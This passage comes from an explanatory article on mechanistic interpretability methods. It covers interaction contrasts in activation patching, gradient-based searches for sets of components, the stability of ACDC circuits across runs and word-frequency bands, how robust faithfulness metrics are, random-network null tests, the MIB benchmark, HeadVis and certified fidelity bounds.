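Here u and v are replacement outputs for A and B, 0 stands for the clean output, and Y is the logit difference. T is zero exactly when patching B changes Y by the same amount whether A is clean or changed. For the additive hypothesis in the table, T = 4 − 1 − 3 + 0 = 0. For the interacting one, T = 6 − 0 − 3 + 0 = 3, because patching B adds 3 when A is clean and 6 when A has changed. In the example with two interchangeable heads, T is 0 − 4 − 4 + 4 = −4. Computing each T requires two runs that single-site patching omits, one with A changed and B held clean, and one with both replaced.

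They applied this to the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, with four S-Inhibition heads as A and three Name Movers as B. Each usable combination of heads and prompt gave 256 contrasts. In the median combination, their typical size (root mean square) was 0.007 logits, or 2.62% of the Name Mover's typical effect. Individual contrasts could be larger, with a median of 17.4% for the largest in each combination. A preregistered repeat on 24 new prompts met both of its criteria for a small contrast in all eight sentence templates.

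The Name Mover's effect carried over closely, but this result is limited because the experiment forces the head's output to a chosen value. S-Inhibition heads then can't influence that output in their usual way, through the Name Mover's queries. Effects can change much more when head outputs aren't fixed. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed S-Inhibition head 8.6, the harm done by the two Negative Name Movers fell by half.

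The comparison with control heads was also inconclusive, because most of the contrasts for four early heads with no known role in the task were too small to separate clearly from numerical error. The preregistered plan required every criterion to pass, so the result is reported as exploratory, and it comes from one small model. It does show that extrapolating to the missing combinations can produce large errors. A cubic model fitted to the single-site data predicted the contrasts with a median error of 7.45 logits, while guessing zero gave an error of 0.010.

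### Searching for sets of components

Patching several sites together raises the problem of which ones to choose. GPT-2 small has about 10¹⁹ different sets of 14 heads. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, search for the set with the largest joint effect by gradient descent. They give each component i a mask mᵢ between 0 and 1 and mix its two outputs:

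output = (1 − mᵢ) × output in the current run + mᵢ × output on the altered prompt

The algorithm then adjusts all the masks to minimise

1 / (1 + effect) + λ₁ Σ mᵢ + λ₂ Σ mᵢ(1 − mᵢ)

The first term rewards a large effect and keeps the objective on a similar scale for different metrics. The second favours small sets, and the third pushes each mask towards 0 or 1. All masks start at 0.5, and the two penalties grow during the search. After each pass through the data, the algorithm selects the components whose masks exceed 0.5 and stops once the selection is small enough.

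Starting the masks at 0.5 helps with redundancy. For the two interchangeable heads, the logit difference is 4 × (1 − m₁m₂). In the clean run, both masks are 0 and changing one has no effect. At 0.5, raising either mask by 0.1 lowers the logit difference by 0.2, so a gradient-based search finds both heads. Two simpler methods would miss them: top-k, which scores each component alone and takes the best, and greedy search, which adds whichever component helps most at each step.

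Yan and colleagues compared the three searches on gender bias by intervening on the heads' attention weights. Like Vig and colleagues, they measured the proportional change in a bias ratio. The table shows the effect of the chosen 10% of heads, with the time for the whole search in brackets. They left out searches that would have taken more than two days.

| Model and dataset | Top-k | Greedy | Gradient search |
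|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium, WinoGender | 0.191 (2.8 min) | 0.208 (357 min) | 0.203 (1.6 min) |
| GPT-2 medium, WinoBias | 0.374 (8.2 min) | 0.391 (1,002 min) | 0.381 (5.3 min) |
| GPT-2 XL, WinoBias | 0.523 (63 min) | – | 0.546 (11 min) |
| Llama-3.2-1B, WinoGender | 0.450 (10 min) | – | 0.366 (1.9 min) |
| Llama-3.2-1B, WinoBias | 0.279 (27 min) | – | 0.752 (5.8 min) |

The gradient search comes close to greedy search in a small fraction of the time. It usually beats top-k, though not for Llama on WinoGender at this set size. The small gaps on the GPT-2 models suggest that most of the effect there comes from heads that also matter individually. The method needs tuning and can settle on a suboptimal set. It also searches for a large joint effect but doesn't explain how the heads in the set interact.

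When the researchers searched heads and MLP neurons together, the search selected almost only neurons, which are far more numerous and have a stronger combined effect. They therefore treated each layer's MLP as one component. A search of LLaMA-13B for ten components then selected eight heads and two MLPs for arithmetic prompts such as "x = 5, y = 2, x + y =".

On single neurons, the gradient search is much faster than top-k, taking about 4 minutes instead of 17 hours for GPT-2 medium. But the effects it finds are implausibly large. With at most 5% of the neurons, top-k reached a proportional change of 103 in the bias ratio, and the gradient search reached 68 million. When Vig and colleagues changed "nurse" to "man" in the prompt, the ratio changed by only about 93. Patching that has hundreds of thousands of times that effect probably puts the model in a state that no prompt would produce,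 so the search may be finding ways to break the model rather than the neurons that normally carry gender bias.

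## Would another dataset, run or method give the same trace?

A search for important components returns one set, but changing the prompts, repeating the run or using another algorithm may produce a different one. The method may be unstable, or the model may have several routes to the same answer. Such redundancy is a fact about the model, so a good account should include it. If the method is unstable, its results can't support the claim that the model uses particular edges.

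### One task, 75 circuits

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, measured how much circuits change when the words change but the task doesn't. Each prompt has five random words, a sixth word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. The model should continue with the sixth. The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the models' training data and wrote a separate set of prompts for each band, using lower-case words matched for length. A fifth set drew on all four bands in proportion to their natural frequency.

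Researchers ran ACDC, the edge-pruning algorithm, on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Three runs on each set of prompts, with new words each time, produced 75 circuits. They measured the overlap between circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. For example, two circuits of 1,000 edges each with an index of 0.385 share 556 edges.

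| Model | Same band, different runs | Different bands |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 |

In the largest model, circuits from two runs on the same word-frequency band agree hardly any better than a circuit for rare words and one for common words. A difference between one rare-word circuit and one common-word circuit is therefore weak evidence that the model handles the two kinds of word by different mechanisms. Word frequency has a statistically reliable effect in every model, but the effect is small compared with the disagreement between runs.

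### Testing a circuit on the other prompts

A transfer test runs each circuit on prompts from the other bands. Most circuits did well, but accuracy depended on the direction of transfer. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92.1% accuracy on more common words, while circuits from the two more common bands reached only 71.7% on rarer words. The rare-word circuits were somewhat larger and contained most of the other circuits' edges. The circuits therefore weren't fully interchangeable, but the difference in size could explain this without any specialised mechanism.

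To look for specialisation directly, Bayat Makou and colleagues took the core of edges found in all five conditions and added the edges specific to one band. The accuracy gain on the other bands was 81 to 97% of the gain on the band where ACDC had found the edges. They define the added edges as those found for one band only, but the reported gains equal the whole gap between the core and the full circuit, so the added edges seem to include some that several bands share. That would make good transfer less surprising.

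A simpler result supports their conclusion better. The strict core alone retained 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model and only 14% in the largest. Adding edges found in three or four of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the missing accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters, so edges unique to one band were almost unnecessary.

The band where ACDC had found the edges kept a small advantage of 0.016 to 0.029 on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1. The researchers attribute this to using activations from corrupted prompts, because the advantage disappeared when they used zeros instead. But the larger models barely work with zeros, so that test could hardly have detected an advantage. With average activations, the advantage wasn't statistically significant, but in the three largest models it was 0.05 to 0.07, larger than with corrupted prompts. A modest amount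 of specialisation is still possible.

### Keeping a component or keeping a connection

Circuit scores also depend on what the experimenter leaves intact. In edge-level evaluation, only the selected connections carry signals from the original prompt. In source-level evaluation, a component with any selected outgoing connection keeps all of them. A head in the first layer of GPT-2 small has 409 outgoing connections, so if a circuit includes one, source-level evaluation keeps the other 408 too.

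Source-level evaluation raised the strict core's accuracy by 85 percentage points in Pythia-1.4B, from about 0.12 to about 0.97, and by 22 points in Pythia-70M. The core includes only some of the necessary connections, but they start from many of the circuit's components, so source-level evaluation restores much of what ACDC removed. A high source-level score can show that a circuit includes useful components, but not that the listed connections are enough. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that most circuit studies evaluate at the level of components.

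### A case with two real mechanisms

Good transfer is informative only if the test can detect a real difference. To check this, the researchers trained small four-layer transformers on a task with two rules, using a token at the start of the prompt to indicate which one applies. One rule is to copy a word from the prompt, as in the main task, and the other is to ignore the prompt and answer from a table memorised in training. Seven of ten models learned both rules. In six of these seven, removing attention heads damaged only the copying and removing MLPs damaged only the memorised answers, so the two rules used different parts of the model.

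In these six models, circuits from repeated runs on one rule had a Jaccard index of 0.789, compared with 0.211 for circuits from different rules. Edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The same procedure can detect two mechanisms when they are this distinct, but it is less certain that it would detect two partly overlapping mechanisms in a pretrained language model.

A smaller study of subject-verb agreement also found broad transfer between frequency bands, but its rare-word circuits were not consistently larger. Both studies used Pythia models and varied only word frequency. They also treated an edge as a single unit across all token positions, so two bands could use the same edge at different positions without the test detecting the difference. Word frequency did affect how late the final prediction emerged, which comparing circuits alone wouldn't have revealed. The prediction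 emerged 78 to 90% of the way through the layers for rare words, compared with 61 to 72% for common ones.

### Rival explanations in tiny networks

In a large model, circuits might differ only because the search is imperfect. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, ruled this out by studying networks small enough to check every candidate. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed exclusive-or (XOR) perfectly. XOR can be computed in more than one way, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A", which have different intermediate values.

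The researchers found more than one explanation at every stage. Several sub-networks reproduced the output without error, and a single sub-network could have several consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates. When they instead started from an algorithm and used interchange interventions to look for it in the network, two different algorithms matched perfectly, each in more than one place. No amount of extra data would help us choose between these explanations, because all of them already have perfect scores.

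Real circuit searches add sampling error. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), from the same group, measured this for gradient-based circuits. For Llama-3.2-1B on the task of completing a year with a later one, pairs of circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.64, while the standard deviation of the circuits' error was only about 4% of its mean. Circuits with nearly identical error can therefore contain noticeably different edges. The paper also found that gradient estimates of an edge's effect vary more across inputs, relative to their average, than the exact effects do, so a small set of prompts can give a misleading ranking of edges even when the true effects are fairly steady.

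### The score depends on how the rest is removed

Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit for the indirect object identification (IOI) task retained 87% of the model's logit difference. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit in other reasonable ways and got scores ranging from below 0% to above 100%. Scores were lower when they replaced the removed parts with activations from a single altered prompt instead of averages, and when they removed parts at every token position instead of only at the positions the circuit leaves out.

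When Miller and colleagues removed edges instead of whole heads, the score rose, to a median well over 100% in the version closest to the original hypothesis. Bayat Makou and colleagues found the opposite, with much lower scores on the edge-level test. One likely reason is that Miller and colleagues measured logit difference, which goes up when connections that work against the right answer are removed. Edge-level tests are more specific, but they don't always give lower scores.

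Even the order of the arithmetic matters. Take two invented prompts:

| Prompt | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 75% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 500% |

Dividing the circuit's average by the model's average gives 85%, while averaging the two percentages gives 288%. Wang and colleagues used the first calculation. Miller and colleagues found that the second gave substantially higher scores, with a few prompts scoring in the tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore match the model on average while far exceeding it on some prompts and falling short on others.

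The choice of replacement can also change which circuit is correct. In the compiled transformer that computes the fraction of tokens that are "x", a head uses information about token positions from the input. This information is the same for all texts of the same length, so the edge that carries it looks unnecessary when activations are swapped in from another such text. Setting the edge to zero removes the information, which makes the edge essential. Earlier researchers had used a circuit defined by zeroing to evaluate search methods that swap activations. When Miller and colleagues instead defined the circuit by swapping, three methods that had seemed imperfect recovered it exactly.

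Shi and colleagues turned criteria for circuits into formal hypothesis tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024). Bayat Makou and colleagues cite this work as evidence that many published circuits fail strict tests of whether they are both sufficient and necessary. The heads listed in a circuit that fails can't be called the complete mechanism, though they may still be relevant.

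### The dead salmon test

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis tested many places in its brain without correcting for the number of tests, so by chance it found some whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a similar check for neural networks, which is to run the whole analysis again on networks of the same design with random weights. If T is the score on the trained network and B is the number of random networks, then

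p = (1 + number of random networks scoring at least T) / (B + 1)

If 7 of 100 random networks score at least as well as the trained one, p is (7 + 1)/(100 + 1), or about 0.08. This is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the result wouldn't count as evidence that training produced the effect.

The paper compared probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model, with probes on randomly initialised versions of it. The probes on BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews much better than guessing, but at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those on the random versions. For parts of speech, only the middle layers gave distinguishable results. Much of this information is already in the words themselves and is preserved by random layers, so the comparison measures what the trained layers add.

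The same test would apply to circuits, though the paper didn't run it on any. It could have caught the nonlinear maps that Sutter and colleagues fitted perfectly to random networks on the IOI task. Bayat Makou and colleagues used an easier comparison and found that each of their circuits outperformed 100 random sets of edges from the same trained model. Random edges may not even connect the input to the output, so beating them shows only that ACDC chose edges better than chance.

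### Ranking the methods

The MIB benchmark of Mueller and colleagues fixes many of these choices. It gives every method the same original and altered prompts, covers four tasks, and keeps a private test set whose IOI sentences use new names and objects. Each method produces circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. Each circuit's faithfulness, f, is its logit difference rescaled as in activation patching, so that 0 matches the model with everything replaced and 1 matches the full model.

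The benchmark then summarises f over all sizes in two ways. The circuit performance ratio is the area under the curve of f, so it is higher for circuits that do the task well, including those that do it better than the model. The circuit-model distance is the area between the curve and 1, so it increases whether f is below or above 1. If f is 0.5 over half the range of sizes and 1.5 over the other half, the ratio is 1.0, the same as if f were 1 at every size, but the distance is 0.5.

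Gradient-based attribution and methods that learn which edges to mask performed best at finding circuits, and a version of EAP-IG had the best average result. The benchmark also tests how well methods locate a variable, such as the carry in a sum. Distributed alignment search did best on this test, and features from sparse autoencoders were no better than the ordinary coordinates of the model's internal vectors.

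These rankings barely reflect how well methods find very small circuits. Both areas give equal weight to equal ranges of size, so half the score comes from circuits with more than 50% of the edges and only 1% from circuits with fewer than 1%. A method whose circuits recovered nothing at 2% of the edges but everything from 5% upwards would have a distance of about 0.03, the same as EAP-IG's for IOI in GPT-2 small. Yet ACDC's circuit for completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" had only 0.2% of GPT-2 small's edges.

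On the copying task, ACDC's circuits had 88 to 96% accuracy in the four larger Pythia models, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size had 2 to 15%. The EAP-IG circuits needed two to five times as many edges to recover half of the model's accuracy. The comparison favours ACDC, because Bayat Makou and colleagues used its circuits to set the size. Still, a method that ranks first over all sizes can be a poor choice for finding a small circuit.

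### The same head on ordinary text

A circuit can be stable on its own task and still give a misleading description of its parts. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for viewing what an attention head does across a large sample of text, and applies it to heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku that earlier studies had examined on narrow tasks.

One head helps the model keep track of line length by attending from one line break to the previous one. On ordinary text, it also joins the parts of long words and the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". These three behaviours formed separate clusters in the head's queries, keys and outputs. A label based on the line-length task would therefore miss most of what the head does. Even "joins the parts of years" was too broad, because when the researchers tried different years in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only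 for 1000 to 1986.

Researchers in a narrow study found that another head picks out the correct option in multiple-choice questions, and they mistook this for all it does. None of the texts that activated the head most were multiple-choice questions. It seems to find whatever content the model is about to repeat, such as the right label for a sentiment or the next speaker in a dialogue. Luger and colleagues think this may be a single general behaviour, but they don't yet have a description precise enough to test.

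A third head was easier to understand on artificial sentences than on real ones. In 185 sentences that wrongly placed five cities in one country, the country's name attended most to the foreign city 98% of the time. The pattern was rarely as clear in real texts. In one, "Ivory" (from "Ivory Coast") attended to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that position, and replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" cut the attention from 0.87 to 0.08. The head seems to attend to places that don't belong in this text too, but the words alone could not have shown this.

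### Repeated runs and error bars

The easiest way to guard against an accidental circuit is to extract it several times and keep the edges that appear in most runs. In the copying study, combining runs this way raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three runs, or five for models with a billion parameters or more. Extracting their 75 circuits took about 736 GPU-hours, so repeated runs would take a lot of compute for much larger models. They also advise testing each circuit on the other conditions before claiming that two circuits represent different mechanisms.

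Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, adds error bars to the scores themselves. A patching result is an average over whichever prompts and interventions the experimenter tried. Asiaee asks experimenters to declare in advance which prompts X and interventions I a claim covers, and to write the claim as

θ = E[Y(X, I)]

where Y is a score between 0 and 1 and E is the average over everything declared. After n random tests, a standard bound known as Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of

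√(log(2/δ) / 2n)

where δ is the allowed chance of being wrong. For a margin of 0.02 with 95% confidence, this requires about 4,600 tests.

The bound holds only if the experimenter chooses n in advance. People often check after 100 tests, then after 500, and stop when the result looks good, which raises the chance of stopping on a lucky result. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, intervals that remain valid however often the experimenter checks. One version also narrows faster when the scores vary little. For a 13-head IOI circuit, it took 102 tests to establish an average recovery of at least 90%, compared with 1,875 for the version based on Hoeffding's inequality.

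Reporting the interventions can matter more than reporting error bars. In one experiment, Asiaee halved a 512-neuron layer in a network that classifies handwritten digits, then compared the small and original versions after swapping neuron values between images. The best small version agreed with the original 99.0% of the time when each neuron had a 10% chance of being swapped, and 68.9% when the chance was 50%. A claim that the small network is faithful is therefore incomplete without the swap rate.

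A certified score doesn't identify the mechanism. Asiaee also certified a recovery of at least 95% for a circuit of only three Name Movers. This is expected, because restoring their clean outputs also restores what earlier heads contributed to them. The method counts any recovery above 100% as 100%, so it hides the kind of overshoot Miller and colleagues found on individual prompts.

### Telling redundancy from noise

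More tests of the same kind won't help if a model has two routes that each suffice. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal OR circuit, in which nodes A and B both copy an input X. If the experimenter sets whatever is outside the circuit to 0, then A alone, B alone and both together all reproduce the output. Choosing the smallest circuit still leaves a tie between A and B. Forcing one node to 1 while X is 0 breaks the tie:

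| Circuit | Output with A forced to 1 | Output with B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both nodes matches the model. If a search returned A on one run and B on the next, the difference would reflect a real property of the model, even though the search would look unreliable.

In the copying study, 87 to 93% of the edges unique to one band appeared in only one of three runs, so a claim that the model uses such an edge for rare words has almost no support. The claim that the models copy with previous-token and induction heads is much safer, because 85 to 100% of that mechanism was in the shared core.

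It's less clear whether the models have redundant routes. Removing only the edges of any one circuit reduced accuracy to less than half a percent, so the models had no complete route outside that circuit. They could still have alternatives for parts of the route, or the circuits ACDC found could differ only in edges that hardly matter. To find out, an experimenter would have to take two circuits and remove the edges unique to each, first separately and then together. If the model fails only when both sets are missing, each set can substitute for the other.
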